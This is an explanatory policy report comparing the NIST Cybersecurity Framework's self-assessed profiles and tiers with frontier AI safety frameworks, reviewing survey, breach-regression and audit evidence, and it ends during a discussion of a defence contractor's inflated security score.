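# Do Voluntary Profile-and-Tier Frameworks Change How Frontier AI Developers Manage Risk? Evidence from Cybersecurity

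## How profile-and-tier frameworks work, in cybersecurity and in AI

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of attacks on computer systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency with no regulatory powers, first issued it in 2014. An organisation that uses the CSF describes its security in a document called a profile, and may also rate how rigorously it manages risk on a scale of four implementation tiers. Since 2023, companies that build the most capable AI models have published related documents called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In both fields, the organisation that writes the document usually also judges its own compliance. This arrangement is more than a decade old in cybersecurity and about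 three years old in AI.

### Where the CSF came from

The CSF began as a substitute for legislation. After Congress failed to pass a cybersecurity law, as Power Magazine (2014) reported, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. It directed NIST to lead work on a framework for critical infrastructure, which the order defined as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. NIST held five workshops and reviewed more than 245 responses from infrastructure owners, vendors and consultants. It published the *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) exactly a year after the order. In it, NIST described the framework as a way to manage risk "without placing additional regulatory requirements on businesses".

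Congress gave NIST a standing mandate for the work later in 2014. NIST released version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, when it dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title and broadened the framework to organisations of every size and sector. By then the framework was no longer entirely voluntary. President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to use it in May 2017, and NIST (2018) reported that Italy, Israel and Uruguay had adopted it or their own version of it. Some companies now require their suppliers to use it.

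### The Core, profiles and tiers

The CSF has three parts, the largest of which is the Core, a list of security outcomes grouped under six broad functions. The first five were Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024) added the sixth, Govern, which covers strategy, policy and oversight. The functions divide into 22 categories, and those into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory states a result and leaves the method open. One reads: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." The organisation decides how often to do this, with what software, and who is responsible. NIST refers organisations to separate catalogues for specific controls, meaning safeguards that somebody can check as present or absent.

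A profile applies the Core to one organisation. The current profile lists the outcomes the organisation achieves now, and the target profile lists those it wants to achieve. The organisation then plans work to close the gaps between the two.

Implementation tiers describe how rigorously an organisation manages cyber risk overall. At Tier 1 (Partial), it deals with risk case by case and knows little about the risks its suppliers pose. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), management has approved certain practices, but no policy covers the whole organisation and staff share information informally. Tier 3 (Repeatable) requires a formal policy that staff carry out as intended and review regularly. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), the organisation changes its practices in response to past incidents and predictive indicators, and its executives monitor cyber risk in the same context as financial risk.

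Take an invented firm of 80 people that processes bills for medical clinics. It picks three outcomes from the Core.

| Outcome | Current profile | Target profile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of hardware | A spreadsheet, 14 months old | A list that updates whenever a device joins the network | No tool for finding devices |
| Authentication of users | Passwords for everyone, multi-factor login for nine administrators | Multi-factor login for everyone | 71 staff accounts |
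| Backups | Nightly copies, never restored in a test | A restore test every quarter and one copy offline | No test, no offline copy |

The firm puts backups at the top of its list because an attacker who encrypted its files would stop all billing. It gives each gap an owner and a deadline. Its directors then read the tier descriptions and conclude that the firm is at Tier 2. They have approved security practices but never issued a firm-wide policy, and they know their cloud provider carries risks but don't act on them consistently. They set Tier 3 as the target.

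The exercise could do this firm a lot of good, because it has recorded that the backups were never tested and given someone a date by which to test them. NIST describes the process in five steps: set the scope, gather information, write the profiles, analyse the gaps, then act on the plan and update the profile. None of these steps requires an outsider, so there may be nobody outside the firm who could notice a mistake.

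The firm chooses what its profile covers. It could leave out an old server inherited from an acquired clinic, and the profile would then omit an attacker's most likely way in, even if everything else in it were accurate. The firm also writes the entries. In the 2014 and 2018 versions, NIST defined the current profile by the outcomes an organisation is achieving. The 2024 definition covers outcomes it is achieving "(or attempting to achieve)", with some account of how or to what extent. This lets an honest firm record partial progress, but a less careful one can list "backups" when its copies may not restore, and the format includes no check for this. Whether the plan has been carried out is also for the firm to decide.

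Organisations have even more freedom in choosing a tier. According to NIST's quick-start guide to the tiers (NIST, 2024), leadership generally makes the choice, and an organisation may use NIST's tier descriptions, customise them, write new ones or substitute a set it already has. This freedom matters because NIST's descriptions are demanding. Tier 3, for example, requires policies that people implement as intended. But the people who wrote the policies may also decide whether they meet that requirement.

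NIST states in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in August 2026, that it does not certify CSF implementations and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity. Organisations may seek a third-party assessment, an option that NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) mentions briefly, but they are not required to. They do not need a consultant to use the framework, and NIST lets them decide how to measure whether it works. Organisations generally do not share their profiles publicly.

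There is a decent argument for letting firms assess themselves. A firm that uses the CSF to decide where to spend next year's security budget has little reason to deceive itself, and an outside inspection would cost money and might teach managers to keep weaknesses out of their own records. NIST cautioned in 2018 that phrases like "compliance with the Framework" could be confusing because organisations use it in so many ways. The argument is weaker when a firm shares its rating with outsiders. NIST suggests showing a current profile to business partners and prospective customers, and its 2023 draft of version 2.0 listed reporting to a government regulator among the uses. A customer who reads the billing firm's profile wants to know whether the firm can restore its backups, but the firm wants the contract, which gives it a reason to overstate its security that it doesn't have when the profile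 is only for internal use.

### Are the tiers maturity levels?

The four tiers look very much like maturity levels, which are steps on a scale that rates how fully and reliably an organisation carries out a practice. NIST at first denied that the tiers were maturity levels, but later stopped denying it.

In 2014 NIST wrote that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels" and that success with the framework depends on achieving the outcomes in the target profile, not on the tier. Yet the same passage recommended using existing maturity models to help choose a tier, and encouraged organisations at Tier 1 to consider moving up. *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Framework Components*, a page NIST created in 2015, stated that the tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". It explained that they were meant to help an organisation judge whether it had integrated cyber risk closely enough into the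 rest of its risk management, given its mission, its regulators and its appetite for risk.

Version 1.1 repeated the denial word for word in 2018, but NIST added text that weakened it. NIST now said that the target profile should reflect the criteria of the target tier, and a new section on self-assessment listed determining the current tier as one way to evaluate an organisation's approach to risk. The same section warned against "reliance on artificial indicators of current state and progress", and a tier number can become such an indicator.

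In January 2023, NIST's *CSF 2.0 Concept Paper* reported that organisations were using tiers to help measure the maturity of whole programmes, and even the implementation of single subcategories, despite the framework's statement that tiers are not maturity levels. The paper promised that version 2.0 would "better describe the relationship between Tiers and maturity model concepts", but declined to supply a maturity model or a single method of assessment because organisations differ too much. In the final text of February 2024, the pages on tiers contain neither the earlier statement nor the promised description. The sentence that tied success to the target profile is also gone, and the current FAQ no longer includes the question about maturity levels.

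The deletion does not mean that NIST changed its position. NIST still recommends a higher tier only where risks or mandates are greater, or where the benefit justifies the cost, and it wrote in the 2023 draft that not every organisation needs to be at a particular tier. The billing firm might rationally stay at Tier 2 for years. More importantly, the tiers cannot serve as a maturity scale for comparing organisations, because users may rewrite the descriptions, and a 3 at one firm may then mean something different from a 3 at another.

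Organisations still use the tiers as a maturity scale. Ensign InfoSecurity's *Assigning CSF Maturity Tiers to SP800-53 controls* (2023), a security firm's submission to NIST, attached a tier to each control in a federal catalogue so that assessors could "calculate maturity scores using NIST CSF". Secure Controls Framework's *NIST CSF Tiers vs SCF Maturity Model* (2025) called the tiers "nebulous" and complained that people often view them as a maturity model that an assessor can use. Its publisher has its own maturity model to promote, but NIST's concept paper supports the observation. A published figure for "CSF maturity" therefore comes from a scale that somebody other than NIST has built or adapted, and two such figures may not be comparable even when both run from 1 to 4.

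### What AI took from this design

NIST carried part of the design over to AI. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), issued in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI systems. It also has a Core of functions, categories and subcategories, with four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. It has profiles, including current and target profiles that work much as they do in the CSF, but no tiers. NIST had kept all three parts when it adapted the CSF to privacy, so adapting the format to a new field did not require dropping the tiers. A company that follows the AI RMF can describe its practices and goals, but NIST gives it no ready-made scale on which to rate itself Repeatable or Adaptive.

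Frontier safety frameworks have a different origin. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's comparison of the texts, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR advocates these policies as well as cataloguing them, though it quotes the passages on which it bases its counts.

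A typical framework starts from a threat model, a plausible way a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. From the threat model, the developer derives a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had a threshold for models that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests each model for signs that it has reached the threshold. If it has, the framework requires security for the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy, and measures that stop users from using the dangerous ability. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for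 a model that reaches its "High" level, and while the model is still in development if it reaches "Critical".

METR found measures for safe deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates in all twelve documents, and security for model weights in eleven. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the developer to tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities. A weaker test can place a dangerous model below a threshold, so that the measures tied to that threshold are not applied. These counts do not measure the quality of the provisions, which outside reviewers have scored separately.

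### Rating an organisation and rating a model

CSF tiers rate organisations, while AI capability thresholds separate models by the risk they pose. The two are easy to confuse because both divide a range into steps and the terms are similar. Microsoft sorts its models into low, medium, high and critical risk, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define "systemic risk tiers". A firm that moves from Tier 2 to Tier 3 has become better at managing risk, if its rating is honest, and the new rating creates no further obligation. When a model's rating rises from medium to high, the model has become more dangerous and its developer has promised to respond with better security, restrictions on use or a delay.

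Firms that rate their own security under the CSF mainly have an incentive to overstate it. AI developers have the same incentive once a model crosses a danger threshold, because they must then judge whether their own safeguards are strong enough. But they also usually gain by understating the model's dangerous abilities. Although a developer may like to boast of a capable model, finding that it has crossed a threshold costs money and may delay the launch. A frontier safety framework can therefore fail through either error.

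The cybersecurity record therefore bears most directly on the safeguards. A developer's statement that its security would keep out a certain class of thief is a claim about an organisation's controls. It is much like the claims companies have been making about themselves under the CSF, and sometimes concerns the same controls. The record is less informative about whether a model has reached a threshold, because nothing in the CSF resembles that judgement. Making that judgement is closer to testing a product, with the added difficulty that the tester may not know how to make the product show what it can do.

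The CSF and frontier safety frameworks both rely on self-assessment. Under the CSF, the organisation selects the outcomes, writes the entries and picks the tier. Under a frontier safety framework, the developer usually defines the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. Outsiders take part at some companies, and California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the central judgements still begin inside the company.

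### From a published document to less harm

For either kind of framework to matter, an organisation has to adopt it, adoption has to change how people there work, the changed work has to produce safeguards that function, and the safeguards have to reduce harm. The billing firm has adopted the framework when it finishes its profile. Its work has changed when a technician runs a restore test each quarter, the safeguard works when the data come back complete, and harm falls when the clinics lose a day of billing to a ransomware attack instead of a month. For an AI developer, the corresponding steps are a published framework, evaluations that can delay a release, protections that withstand thieves and determined users, and fewer or smaller catastrophes than there would otherwise have been.

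The chain can break at any link. It breaks right after adoption if an organisation adopts a framework in its documents and public claims but does not change its daily practice, which scholars of organisations call symbolic adoption. Even if practice does change, the safeguard may not work, for example because the technician runs every test on schedule with a faulty script. And even backups that restore perfectly do not prevent harm if the attacker sells the patients' records instead of encrypting them.

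Adoption, changes in process, the effectiveness of safeguards and reductions in harm each require different evidence. A survey that asks companies whether they use the CSF measures adoption. If it also asks what they do differently, it collects their own account of changes in process, but meeting minutes, budgets, interviews and records of delayed launches are better evidence of those changes. Learning whether safeguards work requires testing them, by trying the login, restoring the backup or attacking the model. Breach and loss statistics are evidence about harm, but it is hard to attribute differences in them to a framework, because firms with money and competent staff are more likely both to adopt one and to avoid breaches for other reasons.

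That last kind of evidence is even scarcer in AI. Thousands of companies suffer breaches every year, so a statistician can compare companies that adopted the CSF with companies that did not. The main harms that frontier safety frameworks address, such as a pandemic that a model helped someone start, are supposed never to happen. We would expect a year without one if the frameworks worked, but also if they did nothing and the danger had not yet arrived. Before a disaster, most evidence about these frameworks therefore has to come from the earlier links.

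## Surveys and breach statistics on the Cybersecurity Framework

To find out whether CSF users suffer fewer breaches, researchers would first need to know who those users are, and the US government has never found a reliable way to count them. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, banking and water, and assigns each at least one lead agency. In 2018, 2020 and 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked these agencies what they knew about adoption of the framework.

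### Counting the users

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* reported in February 2018, four years after NIST released the framework, that none of the lead agencies had measured how many organisations used it. The industry councils that represent the 16 sectors had no figures either. Officials attributed this partly to the framework being voluntary. Companies don't have to answer surveys about it either. A trade association and some universities had tried to count users in certain sectors, but none produced a figure for a whole sector.

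Two years later, two of the nine lead agencies had a method for measuring adoption and two more had begun work on one. GAO also interviewed 12 organisations from six sectors for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). All 12 used the CSF fully or in part and reported benefits of varying size, such as a better understanding of their own risks. Some organisations evidently find the framework useful, but we cannot tell from these interviews how common they are, because GAO picked the 12.

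By the time of GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), agencies had measured adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four and done nothing to measure it in the other nine. Even the count of three is generous, because the Pentagon measured adoption in the defence industry by the wording of contracts. About 95% of them contained a clause requiring the contractor to meet a NIST list of security requirements, which the Pentagon had matched to parts of the CSF. But the Pentagon's own inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department did not consistently track whether contractors complied.

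In the government facilities sector, the users were federal agencies, which had to use the CSF under the president's order of May 2017. A year after the order, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework. In the water sector, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted 146 adopters among the 264 utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment programme.

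Agencies also collected figures in sectors where GAO did not think they had measured adoption by 2022, or where they reported only later.

| Sector | Whom the agency heard from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | A poll of 145 security specialists at 77 companies | 71% of respondents used the CSF, most of them together with the Energy Department's own maturity model |
| Information technology | 100 small and medium-sized businesses, late 2019 | 63 used the CSF, alone or with other standards |
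| Food and agriculture | A request to about 350 representatives of companies, governments and universities | Too few replies to be useful |
| Health care | Hospitals that answered a survey, published in 2023 | Respondents had adopted 70.7% of the framework |

These percentages measure different things. The energy figure is a share of people, the technology figure is a share of firms, and the hospital figure is the portion of the framework that hospitals believed they had in place. All three are probably too high, because people who use a framework are more likely to answer questions about it. The samples are also small. Some respondents to the technology survey belonged to other sectors too, but no sector had more than 40 respondents, and each contains thousands of businesses. NIST had counted about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021, but people can download a document without using it.

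In 2020, GAO asked the nine lead agencies to collect and report the improvements that the CSF had brought about. By June 2026 it had closed seven of the nine recommendations as implemented. It closed the Agriculture Department's even though the department had concluded in January 2025 that the extent of improvement was unknown, because companies were unwilling to share the information. The Energy Department told GAO in April 2026 that it relied on "qualitative and indirect indicators", but by June it had not supplied the supporting documents. The Treasury says it has no authority to make banks answer.

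In a later review of ransomware, GAO again recommended that agencies find out which security practices their sectors had adopted. This has probably become harder since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, the Trump administration in 2025 ended the legal framework under which companies and agencies had discussed such matters in confidence.

### The water utilities that asked for help

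The EPA's programme also produced the clearest figure for improvement in GAO's reviews. Utilities that signed up received an assessment, help with an action plan and two follow-up assessments, and 146 had completed all three assessments by October 2021. At the start they reported carrying out 38% of the activities that the EPA had drawn from the CSF's five functions, and after the second follow-up they reported 50%. GAO calls this an increase of approximately 32%, which is the 12-percentage-point gain divided by the starting 38%. By their own reports, the utilities were still not carrying out half of the activities.

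All of these utilities had chosen to take part. A manager who requests a security assessment and then makes time for two more already cares about security and has staff to spare, so such a utility might well have improved without the CSF. The average leaves out utilities that never applied and any that dropped out after the first round, which are the ones least likely to have improved. GAO describes no comparison group of similar utilities that went without help, so nobody can say how many of the 12 points the programme caused.

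The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The utilities got an expert's attention and a written plan along with the framework, and the expert may have mattered more. They also reported their own activities, so part of the rise could come from staff who had learned by the third round how to answer. GAO attributes the improvement only "in part" to the framework.

The Pentagon later gave GAO a similar figure. Defence companies that went through its cyber resilience analysis more than once improved their practices by an average of 42%, but this figure, too, leaves out companies that did not return. The Department of Homeland Security had somewhat better evidence from network scans, which don't rely on organisations' opinions of their own security. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the average number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit kept falling among organisations enrolled in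 its scanning service. However, an organisation that receives regular scans has good reason to fix the flaws they find, whether or not it uses the CSF.

### A regression for every question

None of these figures is about breaches. The closest anyone has come to testing the CSF against breach records is a two-year University of Maryland project sponsored by NIST and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency. In *Cyber Risk Analytics*, Boyson, Corsi and Mann (2017) began with 789 papers on predicting cyber risk and found only 26 academic articles that used any data.

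They then built an online self-assessment with 175 questions that followed the CSF's categories and subcategories. The questions covered concrete practices, such as mapping data flows, storing encryption keys apart from the data, and keeping an incident response team. The team received responses from 153 people, mostly security or IT managers, but many skipped large parts, and each question drew only 40 to 100 answers. The researchers looked up the same organisations in four breach databases and found 163 breaches from 2014 to 2017.

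To connect answers with breaches they used regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding other things constant. The quantity to explain was the number of breaches at a company in a given year. Most companies have none in most years and a few have several, and the standard form of regression handles such lopsided counts badly. The team therefore chose negative binomial regression, which in its usual form looks like this:

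log(expected breaches) = a + b × answer + adjustments for year, industry and firm

If *b* is negative, companies that answered yes had fewer breaches. With a *b* of −0.7, they would have about half as many, since e^−0.7 is roughly 0.5. The model's name comes from its assumption about scatter, which is that if μ is the expected number of breaches, the actual numbers have a variance of μ + αμ². The researcher estimates α from the data. A large α allows for the few companies with far more breaches than expected.

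The team ran a separate regression for each question, both for total breaches and for each of four types: deficient access controls, technical exploits, theft, and behavioural vulnerabilities such as falling for a phishing email. Many practices were associated with fewer breaches. Companies that controlled remote access to their networks had significantly fewer breaches on all five measures, and companies that managed their encryption keys securely had significantly fewer on four.

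The team ran so many tests that chance alone could produce many significant results. Testing 175 questions against five kinds of breach count takes 875 regressions, and the team tested the parts of many questions separately, which brings the total to more than a thousand. By convention, a result is "significant" if pure chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. A thousand such tests on questions unrelated to breaches should therefore produce about 50 significant results. If the tests are two-sided, roughly half of those will point towards fewer breaches.

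The study's appendix lists every practice that went with significantly fewer breaches, and the five lists together have 152 entries. That is well above 50, so luck would be a poor explanation for all of them if the tests were independent. But every test uses the same few dozen companies and the same 163 breaches. If a handful of well-run companies happened to escape attack in those four years, every practice they shared would look protective. Each regression also contains only one practice, so it cannot distinguish the effect of, say, separate key storage from the effect of everything else that careful companies do.

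Boyson and colleagues describe no correction for multiple testing. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with a thousand tests the threshold would be 0.005%. They did highlight practices that were significant for several of the five breach counts (the total and four types), requiring at least three under Identify and Protect and at least two under Detect and Respond. This removes some flukes, but fewer than it would if the counts were independent, because the total includes the four types. For Recover, they highlighted practices based on significance for theft alone.

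Some results look like flukes. Companies that thought they could settle insurance claims faster than their competitors suffered fewer thefts, for no obvious reason. Antivirus software appears among the protective measures, but 97% of respondents had it. With at most 100 or so answers, that finding depends on about three companies that didn't. The behavioural list has 21 entries, but the researchers found only 17 behavioural breaches in the whole period.

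The team also asked companies how much they used the CSF itself for planning and management. Of the 78 that answered, 65 used it at least intermittently and 37 used it frequently or extensively. Use of the CSF is in none of the five lists, although three other standards are, including NIST's own guide to supply chain risk. The study, which NIST sponsored and which used questions built on the CSF, therefore reported no significant link between using the CSF and having fewer breaches. With 78 answers, it could easily have missed a real benefit, so this is only weak evidence that there is none. The team did not examine whether companies at higher implementation tiers had fewer breaches.

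The breach records were also incomplete, as the researchers acknowledged. They collected 414 breaches from all years, and only 7% were duplicates across the four databases. With so little overlap, each database must be missing many breaches, and many are probably in none of them. A company that notices and discloses its breaches will look worse in such data than one that does neither.

Risk Based Security, which supplied one of the databases, reported in February 2017 that the project was still looking for participants. Many of the breaches from 2014 onwards must therefore have happened before the breached companies answered any questions about their defences.

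### Why well-defended firms report more breaches

Because companies buy security after a breach, a useful safeguard can look harmful if researchers ignore which came first. Economists call this reverse causation, because the supposed effect (the breach) led to the supposed cause (the safeguard).

Suppose 100 firms have multi-factor login and 100 don't. Over a year, attackers break into 10 of the firms with it and 30 of those without, so multi-factor login cuts the risk by two thirds. In response, 25 of the 30 install it. A researcher who surveys the firms in December will find 125 with multi-factor login, of which 35 (28%) had a breach that year. Of the 75 without it, only 5 (about 7%) had a breach. The researcher would wrongly conclude that multi-factor login quadruples the risk.

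Attackers' choice of targets biases the comparison in the same direction. A large company with an online shop and a lot of customer data attracts more attacks than a small one, and it also spends more on defence. Neither problem explains the favourable results from Maryland, since both tend to hide the benefits of security. But they make it very hard to learn anything from a raw comparison between firms that use a framework and firms that don't, because CSF users could have more breaches even if the framework works.

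The obvious remedy is to establish whether the investment or the breach came first. Kwon and Johnson did this for American hospitals in 2014 and found that those that invested in security before suffering a breach were less likely to suffer one later. But the early investors may simply have been better run.

### The Israeli survey

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues attempted a more ambitious solution, using a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran from July 2020 to March 2021. Because firms were legally required to reply, 81% of the 2,500 sampled did, which avoids much of the self-selection that spoils the American surveys. Firms reported which of 20 security controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

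As one would expect, a plain regression gave a misleading result. Each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher probability of an incident, even after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and use of cloud services.

To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable. They needed a characteristic that leads firms to have more controls, is not itself a response to attacks, and affects attacks only through those controls. If firms with this characteristic have fewer incidents, the controls must be the reason. The researchers chose the firm's response to security guidance that Israel's National Cyber Directorate had issued in June 2017, at least a year and a half before the incidents in the survey. Of the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 384 said they had implemented it fully. The researchers took this answer as a sign of vigilance,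 since they doubted that these firms had literally followed all of the document's more than 140 pages.

The researchers first estimated how much better protected the implementing firms were, focusing on six basic controls: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. Firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six than otherwise similar firms that had not. The researchers then related this difference to incidents. Their estimates imply that the implementing firms were about 5.8 percentage points less likely to have had an incident. If the six controls account for the whole gap, having all six must reduce the likelihood of an incident by 5.8 divided by 15.4, or about 38 percentage points.

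This would lower the probability of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms at greatest risk, which are large, have high revenues, sell online and use cloud services. Using the number of controls instead, the researchers estimated that such firms could lower the probability from 81% to 58% by having 18 of the 20 controls rather than 13. The adjustment for timing reversed the relationship, so that more security is associated with fewer incidents.

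This is the best evidence that ordinary controls work across a whole economy, but the estimated 38-point reduction is imprecise. Its standard error is 22 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The p-value of 0.09 misses the usual 5% threshold, though the result meets it in a second test, where the researchers assume in advance that controls do no harm.

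The assumption behind the method is also open to doubt. A vigilant firm probably does many useful things beyond the six controls. It may train its staff better or react faster to a warning, and it is likely to have more of the other 14 controls. The calculation counts the benefit of all this as an effect of the six, which would make the estimate of 38 points too high. Gandal and colleagues argue that vigilance affects incidents only through precautions. They concede that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack, and calculate that this would make their estimate too low. Both errors may well be present, and nobody knows which is larger.

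"Incident" also has a broad meaning in this study, covering attempted attacks that a firm's staff had to deal with as well as successful ones. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an incident reported any harm. The study therefore shows fewer attacks that needed a response, but it cannot show that losses were smaller.

The researchers published a breakdown of the share of firms that had to handle an incident, which bears directly on what it means to adopt a framework.

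| | Said they had fully implemented the guidance | Had implemented it partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Had all six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Lacked at least one of them | 38% | 41% |

Firms that claimed to have fully implemented the government guidance had a substantially lower rate of incidents than other firms only if they also had all six basic controls. Among firms that lacked some of the controls, the difference was small. These are raw percentages, so all the warnings about raw comparisons apply, and firms with all six controls oddly had more incidents than firms that lacked some. Still, one would expect this pattern if saying that you follow government guidance does little by itself, and it fits with what hospital studies have found about security measures that exist mainly on paper.

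### Which controls have evidence behind them

Gandal and colleagues deliberately drew no conclusions about individual controls. The most useful source on those is *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), which reviews 18 studies, seven academic and eleven from industry. Several of the industry studies were by insurers and brokers, who can see which of their clients file claims.

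Two measures did consistently well. The first is reducing the attack surface, the parts of a system that an outsider can reach, by closing unused network ports and switching off unneeded services. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations that "hardened" their systems this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best control in its data. The second is installing security updates quickly. Clients of the insurer Coalition that ran software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

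The evidence on multi-factor login is more puzzling. It reduced the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of Microsoft accounts, but had the weakest effect of eleven controls when Marsh compared whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suspect that companies often introduce it unevenly, leaving some accounts or systems unprotected. They also suggest that Marsh's clients, many of them large, may face attackers who know how to get round it.

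The pattern is similar for backups. Ransomware victims that had backups were no less likely to pay than victims that had none. But 65% of those that could recover their data paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't. The medical billing firm described earlier, which made nightly copies but never tried to restore them, could truthfully list "backups" in its profile and still belong to the group in which 84% paid.

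Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. This is awkward for any system in which organisations tick off outcomes. Although the Israeli result came from yes-or-no answers about controls, its breakdown by implementation is consistent with their conclusion. Firms with all six controls had very different incident rates depending on whether they also appeared to be vigilant.

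Their ranking does not prove cause and effect either. Few of the 18 studies were designed to test for causes, and most compare organisations that differ in many other respects. In one study, ransomware victims with multi-factor login were less likely to pay the ransom, although a login procedure does nothing to restore encrypted files. Presumably these organisations were better prepared in general. Companies that sell security products also have little reason to publish a study in which their product fails. The results on patching and attack surface are more believable because they recur in different data sets. They also have a clear technical explanation, since an attacker can't use a flaw that somebody has already fixed or a service that isn't running.

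### Does adopting a framework help?

Frameworks may work by getting organisations to choose good controls and run them properly. Testing this would require comparing organisations that have adopted a framework with those that have not, and very few researchers have made this comparison.

A recent study examined a different framework, the guide to internal control published by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and auditing associations. Internal controls are the checks by which a company keeps its operations and accounts in order. COSO replaced its 1992 guide with a new version in 2013. In *COSO Framework Adoption and Cybersecurity Breaches*, Tadesse, Walton and Zhang (2026) found that companies that adopted the 2013 version had a lower risk of a breach for up to three years afterwards. They also found signs that it helped companies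 identify serious weaknesses in their IT controls before a breach occurred.

Because adoption came before the breaches, simple reverse causation cannot explain this. But better-managed companies may have been more likely to adopt the new version, and good management could also explain their lower risk. The result also does not transfer easily to the CSF. American public companies commonly use COSO's framework for their legally required annual reports on internal control, and at larger companies an outside auditor must give an opinion on those controls. Companies that adopt the CSF face no such requirements for it. If anything, the study suggests that a framework can help when an outsider checks the results.

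Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of ISO 27001, an international security standard that companies can be certified against. The study found that the standard had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators.

Many studies examine the CSF, but few measure harm. *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework* (Salas-Riega, Riega-Virú et al., 2025) reviewed 54 papers and reported a consensus that the CSF is effective in reducing cyberattacks. The evidence it calls robust consists of two studies in Peru, in which organisations that applied the framework raised their cyber maturity by 40% to 55.6%. But a maturity score rises when an organisation implements more of the recommended practices, even if those practices have no effect on attackers. The review sorts other papers under headings such as opinions about effectiveness and proposals for new models, and it acknowledges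 gaps in empirical validation.

No study in this literature compares breaches at Tier 3 organisations with breaches at Tier 2 organisations. A proper comparison would need accurate tier ratings, made before the breaches and on a consistent scale, and far more complete breach records than the Maryland team could assemble. Few usable ratings exist, because organisations rarely publish their profiles and may rewrite the tier descriptions to suit themselves. Only audits that compare scores with practice can establish whether the ratings are accurate. There is decent evidence that patching quickly and closing unused ports makes a breach less likely, but almost none that adopting the CSF or reaching Tier 3 does so by itself.

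## Audits that tested self-assessed security scores

Checking whether a self-assessed rating is accurate requires an outsider's rating of the same organisation, on the same scale and from about the same time. Almost no such pairs of ratings exist for the CSF's implementation tiers. But the governments of the United States, Australia and Britain have required contractors or departments to score themselves on other security scales, and have sometimes had those scores checked.

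### The American defence score

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the Pentagon must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. Under contracts awarded since the end of November 2020, they generally must also report a score for how well they meet them. A contractor can calculate this score, known as the SPRS score, itself and enter it in a Pentagon database called the Supplier Performance Risk System.

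The contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts some for each requirement it does not meet. A gap that could let an attacker exploit the network or carry off data costs five points, a gap with a more limited effect costs three, and most of the others cost one. The possible deductions add up to 313:

score = 110 − points lost (from 0 to 313)

A company that meets every requirement therefore scores 110, and one that meets none scores −203. A score of 0 means the company has lost 110 of the 313 points between those two scores, or about 35%.

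MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. That is 6 points below the maximum of 110, so it counted at most six requirements as unmet. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, which is 252 points below the maximum. The company admitted these facts when it settled a fraud case, according to the US Department of Justice's March 2025 press release, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The consultant found only 22% of the controls in place, or about 24 of the 110, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

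The gaps were also not trivial. The company lost 252 points for roughly 86 missing controls, or just under three points each, which is about the average for the whole list. It would have lost far fewer if it had neglected only paperwork and minor settings.

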